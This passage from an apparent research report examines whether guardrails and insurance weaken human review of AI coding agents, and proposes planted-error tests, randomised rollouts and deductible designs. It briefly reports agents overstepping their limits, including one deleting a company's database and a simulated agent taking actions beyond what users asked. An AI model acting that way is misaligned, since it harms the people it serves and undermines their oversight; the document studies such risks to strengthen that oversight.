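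Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to say they often approved some type of action without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who knew of none). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who approve actions without close review may have more go wrong and so know of more incidents, so the gap doesn't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless. They may also put their effort into watching the agent work, as Anthropic's experienced users seem to.

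The 65 developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported looser approval than other developers for six of the seven types of action. This is also surprising, because in the earlier model a larger possible loss leads to more review. Their employers may have extra checks later in the process that make careless approval less dangerous. If so, this would be an example of protection weakening review, but we can't confirm this from the survey.

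All of these results are self-reported by developers at a single point in time. The researchers had to discard 380 of 583 submissions, many because the respondent finished too fast to have answered properly, so they may have removed some honest answers and kept some false ones.

### Passing tests as proof

Software developers have long used automated tests, which run a program and check that it gives the right results. Tests are a safeguard for code written by an agent, and some developers rely on them instead of reading the code. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found that they often treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. One always told the agent to run the tests and show the results, because checking those was easier than reading the code. Another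 thought that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code.

Here people give the protection itself as their reason for reviewing less, which is rare in this research. Reviewing less may still be reasonable. A thorough set of tests can find errors that a tired reader would miss, and several of the developers recognised that this approach depends on the quality of the tests. But a weak set of tests gives the same green result as a strong one, and the agent may have written the tests itself. Tests of the code also reveal little about what the agent did while writing it, so PocketOS could have lost its database even with excellent tests.

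The interviews suggest that people adjust their effort to what is at stake. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Most developers rarely watched an agent as it worked, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. Dhanorkar and colleagues work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the 17 developers, so the group may not be typical. Agents have also taken on much longer tasks since the summer of 2025.

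*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Sometimes they had useful evidence and misread it. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a great deal between tasks.

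These reviewers were still making an effort but didn't know which check would settle the matter, so neither moral hazard nor complacency describes the problem well. A higher deductible or a stern warning would give them a reason to check more, but they might just run more of the wrong tests. For an auditor, this means that neither a reviewer's confidence nor a log full of activity is good evidence of effective review.

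Confidence is also hard to interpret when a protection is present, because people may be trusting the agent or the protection. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of on-screen warnings for chatbot users, measured trust in the chatbot but couldn't fully separate it from the confidence that came from the warnings.

### Insurance and the reviewer's stakes

No published study appears to have compared how closely people review AI agents under different insurance coverage, either in an experiment or among real policyholders. Claims about whether insurance makes reviewers careless therefore rest on theory and evidence from other fields.

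*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Oytana and Obidzinski, 2025) presents a theoretical model of how the law should divide liability between an AI's manufacturer and a user who decides how much effort to put into judging a case. Liability rules, like insurance, determine how much of a loss the user bears. But the model includes no measurements of real reviewers, so an insurer can't use it to estimate how much insurance would change their effort.

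Experiments that pay people for accuracy come closer, since they change what a person gains or loses by checking. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) varied the bonuses of people who made decisions with AI advice. It concludes that people accept the advice by default when they have too little incentive to question it, even when their own judgement would be better. A bonus that changed with the AI's confidence improved the joint performance of person and AI, but it also made the work more mentally demanding, and people completed fewer tasks.

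A simpler bonus had much less effect in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Raters working without AI help were right 68.9% of the time when offered a bonus for accuracy and 67.3% when not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With AI help, those offered the bonus scored slightly lower, which chance could also explain. The bonus may still be useful, because unassisted raters who were offered it did better on the cases the AI had got wrong, where a human check is worth having.

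The two results are compatible if people respond to money only when it rewards them specifically for correctly disagreeing with the AI. The results could also differ because the experiments used different tasks. In both experiments, people judged an AI's answers or advice, and neither asked them to approve an agent's commands while busy with other work.

Comparing insurance to a bonus is also uncertain because people may respond differently to avoiding a loss than to gaining a reward. More importantly, the experimenters paid the person who did the checking, whereas insurance affects an employed reviewer only if managers pass its effect on. The experiments don't show whether managers do this, and an insurer could find out only by following its own policyholders.

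## Testing whether a new protection has weakened review

To test whether a guardrail or an insurance policy has made reviewers less careful, a company can introduce it to some teams before others and compare how many known errors each group catches. The company also needs figures from before the protection starts, which many companies won't have. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions. A company should therefore start recording these figures a month or two before the protection begins.

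### Choosing what to measure

A company should choose its measures in advance, because afterwards it is easy to pick the one that gives the answer it wants. Five measures are worth recording, and each can mislead on its own.

| Measure | What to record | How it misleads alone |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Share of known bad actions that reviewers stop | Someone who refuses everything scores 100% |
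| Wrong refusals | Share of harmless actions that reviewers refuse | Someone who approves everything scores a perfect zero |
| Time per decision | Seconds from opening a request to answering it | People can wait without reading |
| Details opened | Share of requests where the reviewer opens the full command, file or message | People can open a file and not understand it |
| Losses in production | Cost of each harmful action that took effect | Large losses are too rare to compare over a few months |

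The table omits the approval rate because it can rise even when reviewers are as careful as before. Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 requests are harmful, and reviewers refuse 80 of those and 18 of the 900 harmless ones. They approve 90.2% of requests. A guardrail then removes 90 of the harmful requests. If the reviewers are just as careful, they refuse 8 of the 10 remaining harmful requests and the same 18 harmless ones, so their approval rate rises to 97.1%.

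Faster decisions are also ambiguous. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully.

Losses are ultimately the most important measure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests a way to record problems before they cause large losses. A company takes random samples of AI output and logs each defect's severity and whether someone found it during review, after review but before production, or in production. If more defects are found in production, review may have weakened, even if none has yet caused a large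 loss.

### Planting errors among real requests

A company needs to know which requests were bad to calculate a catch rate, and the simplest way is to plant some. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful.

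A planted request should look as if it came from the agent, but software should intercept it so that approving it has no effect. It might ask to delete a "test" folder whose path leads to live customer data, or to pay a supplier whose account number is one digit off. Someone also has to be ready to tell the security team that the request was a test if a reviewer reports it.

Airports have long done something similar with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scan of a passenger's real bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a projected one. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these images, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The airport's system projected threats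 onto 2.9% of bags.

They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who did better on projected images also did better in the covert tests. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found this link in one dataset but not in another. Screeners found 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for projected images. Planted errors are therefore better for comparing groups than for estimating how many real errors people catch.

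Scores on the projected images rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognise the images. As more screeners approached a perfect score, it also became harder to distinguish between them. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

Screeners sometimes say they can spot a projected threat because it looks artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested this with 83 screeners and 600 images. In about one image in six, the threat was easier to find because it lay at an odd angle to everything around it, but this raised the overall detection rate by only about 1 percentage point. Putting threats in uncluttered bags raised it by about 10 points.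 For agents, this suggests hiding some planted errors in long, complicated requests. Some should also leave no visible sign of failure, like the silent defects that people often missed in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment.

Where a company inserts the errors also matters. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose measuring the share of deliberately seeded flaws that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers. Inserting errors before the guardrail tests that combined protection, but it is a poor test of the reviewers, who see only the errors that the guardrail missed, and those may be unusually hard to catch. To measure review by itself, the company should insert the same errors after the guardrail for every group.

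Planted errors also make bad requests more common, which should keep reviewers more alert, since people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If a guardrail cuts harmful requests from 5% to 0.5% and the company plants errors in another 3%, reviewers still see bad requests 3.5% of the time, and the test hides much of the guardrail's effect on their attention. Planting errors in only 0.5% of requests would affect their attention less, but a reviewer would have to see 2,000 requests to receive ten planted errors, compared with about 345 at the airport's rate.

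### Assigning the protection at random

The company should pair teams that do similar work and toss a coin to decide which team in each pair gets the protection first. The other gets it perhaps three months later. Until then, both groups have the same calendar, agent and planted errors. Wu and colleagues suggest testing whether people review less closely as requests build up during a session, so planted errors should also come at similar points in the day for both groups.

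When the protection is a guardrail, a third group can help explain any fall in the catch rate. One group has no guardrail, a second has one that works silently, and a third has the same guardrail and knows about it. Suppose they catch 80%, 74% and 60% of planted errors. The 6-point gap between the first two groups comes from seeing fewer bad actions, and the next 14 points come from knowing about the guardrail and presumably feeling safer. The silent guardrail must leave no trace on the reviewer's screen, and the test should end before people work out that it exists. A fourth group could be told about a guardrail it doesn't have, but only in a simulation, because this would be dangerous with a live agent.

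A company can't easily randomise its insurance policy, because the policy usually covers all its teams, but it can randomly vary how much of each loss it charges to a team. For example, it might split its teams into two groups, give every team a bonus pool, and deduct $500 for each planted error that a team in the first group approves, but only $100 in the second. The second group then bears a fifth of the charge, much like a company whose insurer pays 80% of a loss. The first group should start with a larger pool to keep the bonuses fair. Teams can't improve their results by hiding mistakes, because the company already knows where the planted errors are.

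This tests whether reviewers respond to financial incentives that reach them. It can't show whether managers would cut review hours after buying insurance, but an insurer could test that across its policyholders. Where pricing rules allow, it could offer a random half of them a discount on a lower deductible. It should compare all the companies offered the discount, including those that refused it, with all those that weren't, because companies that accept may differ from those that refuse. Companies with a lower deductible will also claim for smaller losses, so the insurer should count only losses above the higher deductible.

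### Two experiments to adapt

*Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (Walter, 2026), a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, includes a study with Jan Biermann and John Horton whose design is partly usable. In the main part of the study, 1,263 people guessed the number of dots in each of 16 images, saw an algorithm's estimate and then revised their guess. The algorithm sampled only the edges of each image, where dots were sparse, so its estimates were too low. The researchers randomly varied whether people saw an explanation of the algorithm and, separately, whether they learned the right answer after each round.

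People who saw the explanation and people who learned the answers both followed the algorithm less, but only those who learned the answers guessed more accurately. Neither the explanation nor the answers had a statistically significant effect on how long people took, so a researcher who measured only time would have missed the change. The result also suggests that telling reviewers about each planted error straight away would train them, so it is better to withhold that feedback from every group during the test.

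Another 302 people received both kinds of help and saw an algorithm whose estimates were accurate for some images and too low for others. They relied on the estimates more when they were accurate. But when the estimates were too low, they still relied on them slightly more than did people who had seen only poor estimates. Reviewers might similarly trust a guardrail that handles most actions well even on the few it handles badly, so some planted errors should be of the kinds it tends to miss.

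The study did not test guardrails or insurance, and in its main part the algorithm was always wrong, whereas people reviewing agents have to find occasional errors. A company can still copy the study's method of varying two factors independently and measuring reliance separately from accuracy.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers a closer model. Participants with no software background supervised the simulated day mentioned earlier, in which seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for (overreach). One group had to approve or reject each action, another had an automatic reviewer, and a third set rules in advance to allow, ask about or forbid types of action such as spending money. Yan measured how much overreach each group blocked, whether the required actions still went ahead, how many prompts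 people saw and how much time they spent.

People who approved each action let through about 40% of the overreach. Those who set rules let through about 60%, and they had personally approved 133 of the 148 actions involved. Having rules in place may have made them feel protected, but the groups differed in several ways, so we can't tell. To test this, a company could reuse the simulated day and have everyone approve each action. It could tell a random half that a guardrail had already checked the requests, and vary the penalty for each mistake. The day would need to be longer so that bad actions are rarer, because seven in 18 is far more than most reviewers see.

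### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose the company wants to detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large (80% power). The average of the two rates is 70%, and the standard formula gives the number of planted errors in each group:

n = [1.96·√(2 · 0.7 · 0.3) + 0.84·√(0.8 · 0.2 + 0.6 · 0.4)]² / 0.2² ≈ 82

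The figure of 82 planted errors per group assumes that each error is independent evidence. But one person's results will tend to be alike, because some reviewers are more careful than others. If each reviewer sees ten planted errors and the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, the company has to multiply 82 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9. That brings the requirement to about 156 planted errors per group, which takes 16 reviewers per group and 32 in all.

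Showing each reviewer more errors only slightly reduces the number of reviewers needed. Even with hundreds of errors each, the company would need nine reviewers per group. Teammates also tend to get similar results, which the company must account for if it assigns whole teams to groups. With teams of four and a correlation of 0.03 between teammates' results, each group needs 230 planted errors and six teams. One or two extra teams per group would be better, because the formula underestimates the number needed when there are so few teams.

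Smaller falls are much harder to detect. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes 56 reviewers per group, even before adjusting for teams. Separating out the 6-point effect in the three-group example would take 147. Few companies have that many, but an insurer could combine results from several policyholders that run the same test.

Ten planted errors per person are enough to compare groups but not to judge individuals. Buser and colleagues found that a rough individual score required about 100 projected images, and a score reliable enough to affect someone's job required about 200 or more. Managers should therefore keep these results out of appraisals, which would also give reviewers less reason to try to spot the tests.

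### Reading the result

The company should compare total harm as well as catch rates. Suppose reviewers stop 80 of every 100 harmful actions without a guardrail, but only 60% of those they see with one. If the guardrail blocks 70 of the 100, 30 reach the reviewers and 12 get through, compared with 20 before. Had review stayed the same, only 6 would have got through. The guardrail could therefore have prevented 14 more harmful actions, but weaker review offset 6 of those, or 43%. If the guardrail blocks only 40, 24 get through, which is more than without it. Insurance blocks nothing, so the same fall in the catch rate would double the number that get through from 20 to 40.

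Review could have weakened even if the test finds no statistically significant fall. With 16 reviewers per group, the test would detect a 10-point fall only about a third of the time. The company should report the range of falls consistent with its data and work out whether it could tolerate the largest.

A simple before-and-after comparison can also mislead in several ways.

| What else happened | False conclusion |
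|---|---|
| A model upgrade made the agent err less, so losses fell | The guardrail prevented the losses |
| Reviewers relaxed because the upgraded agent was better | The guardrail made them careless |
| Reviewers grew used to the agent and approved more | The insurance made them careless |
| Reviewers learned to recognise the planted errors | Review improved |
| The company bought the guardrail after an unusually bad month | The guardrail brought losses back to normal |

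Comparing early and late teams over the same months deals with all five, provided that both groups get the upgrade on the same day. The comparison doesn't account for managers who respond to a guardrail by giving the agent riskier work. Losses may then rise even though review is as careful as before, so the company should also log which tasks each team gives its agent.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that tests of this kind are expensive, need people trained in research methods and may have to be repeated after an AI update or a change of staff. A company could plant a few errors throughout the year, which costs little once the software exists, and repeat the full comparison when it changes the protection.

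## Setting the deductible and deciding who bears it

An insurer that can't see how carefully a company reviews its agent's actions can still give the company a reason to be careful by paying only part of each loss. The company then keeps some of the risk it wanted to shed. How much it should keep depends on how large and how rare the losses are, what the company can afford, and whether the reviewers bear any of the cost.

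### Why insurers pay only part of a loss

In *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, Shavell (1979) found that an insurer that can observe how much care customers take can cover the whole loss and charge careful customers less. If the insurer can't observe this, the best policy usually covers only part of the loss.

A later article, Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, gives an example. Someone faces a 10% chance of having to pay $100,000 and could cut it to 7% by spending $1,000 on a precaution. With full cover, this person has no reason to spend the money, so the insurer has to charge at least $10,000. With $60,000 of cover, the person would have to pay the other $40,000. The precaution then saves them $1,200 on average, more than the $1,000 it costs, so it is worth taking, and the premium falls to $4,200. The average total cost, including the precaution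 and the uninsured share, is $8,000 instead of $10,000.

That saving comes with a 7% chance of losing $40,000. Shavell assumes a moderately cautious person who starts with $150,000. For that person, the risk is about as bad as a certain loss of $210, a small part of the $2,000 saved. For an equally cautious person who starts with $50,000, the risk is about as bad as a certain loss of $1,300.

Parra and Winter (2023) show in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* that when the insurer cannot observe how much care the policyholder takes, full cover is never the best policy, but some insurance is always better than none.

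The argument is weaker for claims that other people bring against the company. Danzon, in *Liability and liability insurance for medical malpractice*, finds that the best liability policy for doctors is unlikely to include an automatic deductible or coinsurance, given that courts make errors and defending a claim is expensive. A likely reason is that careful doctors sometimes lose in court, so charging them for every lost case would partly punish bad luck. The same could happen to a company if a court blamed it for an agent's mistake that no reasonable reviewer would have caught. This objection matters less when an agent destroys the company's own data, because no court has to decide who was at fault.

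### How much review a deductible buys

With a deductible, the retained share in the earlier formula for the best review time is the deductible divided by the loss. The results below use the same assumed numbers, including a 1 in 1,000 chance that an action causes a $50,000 loss.

| Deductible | Retained share | Review time | Expected harm per action | Review cost plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
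| $2,000 | 4% | None | $50 | $50.00 |
| $5,000 | 10% | 1.8 minutes | $20 | $21.83 |
| $10,000 | 20% | 3.2 minutes | $10 | $13.22 |
| $25,000 | 50% | 5.1 minutes | $4 | $9.05 |
| $50,000 (no cover) | 100% | 6.4 minutes | $2 | $8.44 |

Raising the deductible from $10,000 to $25,000 saves about $4 per action. Raising it again to $50,000 saves only another 61 cents and effectively cancels the insurance. A company that wants insurance would probably choose a deductible near the middle of this range.

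The company doesn't review at all if the deductible is below c/(k·p), where c is the cost of a minute of review, k is the speed at which review finds problems, and p is the probability of harm. Here that threshold is $2,000. It doesn't depend on the size of the loss, which is a problem when losses are large and rare.

### Rare and very large losses

Suppose the agent's mistake would cost $1 million instead of $50,000, but the chance of it is only 1 in 20,000. Expected harm without review is still $50 an action. The $10,000 deductible is now 1% of the loss, and it would have to exceed $40,000 to make even a few seconds of review worthwhile for the company. The company therefore stops reviewing, and expected harm stays at $50. With 20% coinsurance, the company would pay $200,000 after such a mistake, so it spends 3.2 minutes reviewing each action. This reduces expected harm to $10, the same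 as for the smaller loss.

Armilla AI (2026) already sells AI liability insurance, backed by Lloyd's of London, with limits of up to $25 million per organisation. In one of its examples, a retailer's chatbot promises refunds that the retailer doesn't offer, and the policy pays the settlement and agreed defence costs above the deductible. A $10,000 deductible would be 0.04% of a $25 million claim.

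A fixed deductible also gives a company little reason to limit the damage from a mistake. For example, keeping backups with a second cloud host might cut the cost of a deleted database from $1 million to $100,000. A company with a $10,000 deductible pays $10,000 either way. Under 20% coinsurance, it would pay $20,000 with the backups and $200,000 without them.

According to Parra and Winter, if care affects only whether an accident happens, the best policy has a deductible and pays everything above it, because the size of the loss is then no evidence of how careful the customer was. If care affects only the size of the loss, the best policy covers small losses fully and large ones partially. Insurers don't sell policies like that, and Parra and Winter draw the milder conclusion that deductibles work relatively badly when customers can influence how much they lose. Companies that use AI agents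 influence both whether an accident happens and how much they lose. A reviewer can prevent an accident by refusing a deletion, and a manager can make the worst accident smaller by giving the agent a narrower access token.

A deductible may give companies a reason to swap frequent small losses for rare large ones, a problem Zeckhauser (1995) calls distribution distortion in *Insurance and Catastrophes*. Suppose an agent makes 20 payments of $50,000, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going to the wrong account. The expected loss is $1,000, of which a company with a deductible of $10,000 per loss pays $200. If the agent instead sends all 20 in one batch, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going to the wrong account, the expected loss is still $1,000, but the company's share falls to $10. Batching also saves the reviewer 19 approvals, so nobody at the company has much reason to object.

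For these reasons, an insurer that wants careful review of high-stakes actions should add coinsurance above the deductible. The deductible can stay small, since it would mainly keep out trivial claims. The insurer should cap the coinsurance at an amount the insured company could pay.

Insurers might also lower the deductible when many customers suffer the same loss at once. Zeckhauser points out that an owner may well have been careless if only one house burns down, but that the cause was more likely beyond any one owner's control if the whole neighbourhood burns. If a faulty update led the same agent to delete data at 300 companies in one night, the insurer could learn little from each loss about how careful that company's reviewers were, and waiving part of the deductible would do little to weaken their incentive to be careful. However, the insurer would have to pay more per claim when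 it already had an unusually large number of claims.

### Firms that can't pay a large share

A firm can't lose more than it has. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. That person would pay $1,000 on average for harm that averages $10,000, and so would take too little care even without insurance.

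Coinsurance has the same limit. Suppose a firm with $100,000 of assets has a policy that leaves it 20% of a $1 million liability. It can pay only half of its $200,000 share, so its effective share is 10%. The formula then gives 1.8 minutes of review and $20 of expected harm, which is twice the expected harm for a firm that could pay in full. The policy also doesn't protect the small firm from this loss, which would ruin it either way. The firm might buy such a policy only because a large customer insisted.

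A lower share would protect the firm but weaken its review. The firm would survive paying $30,000, but review only becomes worthwhile at $40,000, so it would approve everything unread. If it had to pay $60,000, it would spend about 50 seconds on each action, and $33 of the $50 of harm would remain. No share works well for this firm, and its insurer would do better to check how it supervises the agent.

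Another answer is to keep firms with few assets out of risky work. Shavell finds that a legal minimum for assets can help, because the poorest firms have the least reason to be careful. But the minimum also excludes some firms whose work is worth more than the harm it risks, so the best minimum is always lower than the largest possible harm. A company that hires a small supplier to run agents on its systems faces a similar choice when it decides how much the supplier must hold in assets.

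### What a mistake costs the reviewer

All these calculations treat the company as the reviewer, but employed reviewers don't pay the deductible. To predict what they will do, we need to know what consequences they personally face for a mistake.

*When Thinking Pays Off*, the bonus experiment by Holstein and colleagues mentioned earlier, includes a simple rule for this. A person can accept an AI's answer or make the effort to work out their own. A right final answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and the effort costs λ. Someone who cares only about these amounts will accept the AI's answer whenever

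P(AI is right) ≥ P(person is right) − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose a reviewer who works through a request reaches the right decision 90% of the time, and would give up $1 to avoid the effort. If a right decision earns the reviewer $2 and a wrong one costs them $18, the last term is 1/20, or 5 percentage points. The reviewer then accepts the AI's judgement without checking only if it is right at least 85% of the time. Now suppose the employer buys insurance and takes mistakes less seriously, and the penalty falls to $3. The last term rises to 1/5, and the threshold falls to 70%. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the smaller penalty leads the reviewer to stop checking.

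Checking takes effort, and some checks aren't worth making. The paper therefore goes too far in treating every decision to accept a less accurate AI as a fault in the incentives.

The experiment compared three reward schemes. Researchers gave 180 people five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted images, each shown with an AI's suggestion and confidence level. One group earned 6p for every right answer. A second earned 3p, plus a flat bonus of 3p if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. The third also earned 3p, plus a targeted bonus of 6p for solving images on which the AI had low confidence.

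| Pay scheme | Accepted the AI's answer without trying | Accuracy | Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% | 17.3% |
| Flat bonus | 13.0% | 63.2% | 45.4% |
| Targeted bonus | 19.9% | 65.3% | 31.8% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced uncritical acceptance, but accuracy barely moved. The paper reports the differences in accuracy as statistically significant, but they are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and groups of 60 people would normally be far too small to distinguish a difference that small from chance. The targeted bonus looked most useful on the images that people tend to judge better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. It also slowed people down, so they finished about 24 images instead of 25 and got roughly 15 right instead of 16.

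The last column explains much of why the flat bonus failed. Some people who solve an image honestly will agree with the AI, as 17.3% did when there was no bonus. With the flat bonus, 45.4% did, and participants said the higher pay led them to "solve" images they would otherwise have left to the AI. If a company rewarded reviewers for opening the details of each request, they would probably open many more but catch few additional errors. It would do better to reward reviewers for stopping an action that turns out to be harmful, because they can't earn that reward by agreeing with the agent.

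The researchers didn't vary the penalty for mistakes, so the prediction that a smaller penalty leads to more acceptance rests on the rule alone. Other experiments may not do much to test it either. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed how participants are paid in studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of 88 papers that described the pay, 41 mentioned a basic payment but no bonus. People in those studies may have had almost nothing to lose by accepting a wrong answer, so their behavior is a fair guide only to that of reviewers whom nobody holds responsible.

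### Charging losses to teams

A company can pass its deductible on by charging each loss to the team that approved the action. There seems to be no direct study of this among people who supervise agents, so the case for it rests on theory, which suggests that the charge will often be too weak to make them more careful.

Shavell notes that firms can punish employees only so much, partly because employees can usually cause far more harm than they could pay for. The model suggests that firms reach this limit quickly. If a team of five shares a $10,000 charge equally, each member stands to lose $2,000, the level at which review stops being worthwhile for a 1 in 1,000 risk. For the $1 million loss, each reviewer would need more than $40,000 at stake, and few people would take the job on those terms.

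Charging reviewers for the planted errors they miss, as in the test described earlier, avoids this problem because planted errors can be much more common than real losses. If one request in 100 is a planted error, a $1,000 charge for each one missed gives a reviewer the same incentive as a $10,000 charge for a real loss that happens once in 1,000 requests. The company should also charge for wrong refusals, so that reviewers can't avoid charges by refusing everything. Charging the whole team avoids judging individuals on a handful of errors, but it weakens each reviewer's incentive because teammates share the charge.

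Charging teams for real losses also gives them a reason to hide those losses, just as drivers may not report small accidents. Parra and Winter assume in their model that nobody can force a customer to report an accident. Shavell makes a related point about harm that escapes liability. If only half of a team's mistakes are discovered, a $10,000 charge has the effect of a $5,000 one, and the formula gives 1.8 minutes of review instead of 3.2. The company could double the charge to make up for this, but a team facing $20,000 has even more reason to hide its mistakes.

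Hiding an incident can also make it worse. A team that hides a deleted database for three days will miss Railway's 48-hour recovery window, and a recoverable deletion will become permanent.

A company can encourage teams to report their mistakes by charging less for those reported promptly. Suppose it charges $5,000 for a mistake reported the same day and $20,000 for one that somebody else discovers. A team that thinks only about money will report whenever the chance of discovery is above 25%. But a team that always reports has only $5,000 at stake, so it reviews less than it would if it always reported and faced the full $10,000. That trade-off is probably worthwhile for agents that can do lasting damage within seconds. Complete logs also encourage reporting, because they raise the chance of discovery without raising the charge.

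### Costs that already act as a deductible

The uninsured costs of a mistake, such as lost customers, affect review the same way a deductible does, so an insurer should count them before setting one.

Suppose the $50,000 mistake also drives away customers worth $15,000, a loss no policy covers. With full insurance for the $50,000, the company still has $15,000 at stake and spends 4 minutes reviewing each action. A $10,000 deductible raises this to 5.1 minutes, the same as a $25,000 deductible would at a company with no customers to lose. The $10,000 deductible adds only about one minute of review here, compared with 3.2 minutes at a company with no uninsured costs. Insurers should therefore want the largest deductibles from companies whose mistakes mainly harm strangers, and can accept smaller ones from companies whose mistakes would drive away their customers.

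These estimates are easy to get wrong. A company that signs its customers to three-year contracts may lose few of them after a failure, and one whose customers never learn which supplier's agent was at fault may lose none. Even when a company does lose customers, the loss may not make anyone more careful, because managers may not consider it when they decide how many hours of review to pay for.

The company also bears the cost of any higher premium after a claim. If it pays $40,000 a year and the insurer adds 10% for three years, the claim costs it $12,000 in extra premiums, slightly more than a $10,000 deductible. According to Parra and Winter, the threat of a higher premium makes customers more careful only if an accident reveals something lasting about them, since otherwise a competing insurer would have no reason to charge them more. The threat may work less well for AI agents, because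 a company that has replaced its agent since the accident can argue, perhaps correctly, that the old record is no longer very relevant.

When insurers adjust premiums, they should be wary of relying on the size of the loss. Zeckhauser suggests that the occurrence of a catastrophe may reveal more about future risk than its severity, and compares the bombings of the World Trade Center and Oklahoma City, where the same type of bomb had very different consequences. Similarly, a reviewer who approves the deletion of a live database has made the same mistake whether or not the host can restore it. An insurer that waited for expensive failures before raising premiums would learn about weak review later than it needed to. But if it raised premiums after every near miss, customers would soon stop reporting them.

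## Writing monitoring duties into a policy and verifying them

Under a deductible, a careful company that is unlucky pays as much as a careless one. An insurer that could see how well a company reviews its agent's actions could reward good review directly and take on more of the risk. In practice, insurers have to judge the quality of review from forms, logs and tests, and companies can mislead them in all three.

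### Why an insurer that can see care can cover more

Shavell found that an insurer can cover the whole loss if it can observe care, and this also holds beyond insurance. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) analyses contracts in which one side's effort affects a result that both sides share. If both can see the effort, the contract can require a certain amount, penalise anything less, and leave the risk with whoever is better able to bear it.

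In the earlier model, an insurer that could see the review would insist on 6.4 minutes, for a total cost of $8.44 an action, compared with $9.05 under a $25,000 deductible and $13.22 under a $10,000 one. For a company with 10,000 such actions a year, perfect monitoring would save about $6,100 compared with the larger deductible and $47,800 compared with the smaller one. A company that can afford the larger deductible has little reason to pay much for monitoring unless it badly wants to shed the remaining risk.

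Holmstrom proved that monitoring, however noisy, can make both sides of a contract better off if it provides any information about effort that the loss itself doesn't. For example, suppose a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. If both sides can tell which part broke, he should earn more when that part was outside his control. The proof assumes that monitoring is free and that the contract can use the evidence in any way.

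An agent's log can provide similar evidence. Suppose a reviewer approved a command that the request described as clearing temporary files, but the command deleted customer records. The loss is weak evidence of how careful the reviewer was, so the insurer could waive part of the deductible. It would have no reason to do so if the request displayed the real command and the reviewer approved it in two seconds.

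The insurer can save money by checking only after a bad outcome, or by checking at random. Holmstrom notes that even very rare checks are enough if they are accurate and the penalty can be high. In the model, a company with 80% cover at a fixed premium gains $1.62 per action by halving its review, or about $16,000 a year on 10,000 actions. If the insurer inspects one customer in ten each year, the penalty has to exceed $160,000 to deter this. That is ten times a careful company's annual premium, so a modest surcharge would not be enough.

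### Drivers who agreed to be tracked

Car insurance provides the best evidence that monitoring changes behaviour. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied an American insurer that invited new customers to plug a tracking device into their cars for up to six months. The device recorded mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking. Drivers received an average of about 5% off their first premium for agreeing, and their driving score then raised or lowered later premiums. They could look up their trips online, and the device could beep when they did something that counted against them.

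The data covered more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. Jin and Vasserman compared each volunteer's claims during the monitored period with their claims afterwards, then subtracted the change among unmonitored drivers over the same periods. Volunteers made 23% fewer claims while the device was in the car. It was there for an average of only 142 days, so the estimated reduction for a fully monitored six months is 29.5%. The two groups' claims moved in parallel after the monitoring ended, which supports the comparison.

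The estimate applies to people who chose to be monitored, and only 10% to 20% of customers completed the programme. More than a quarter of those who started dropped out, and the main analysis counts them as unmonitored. If they left because they couldn't improve their driving, the estimate is too high for everyone who started. Jin and Vasserman also can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of being watched. Since high mileage counted against drivers, some of the fall in claims may have come from people driving less rather than better.

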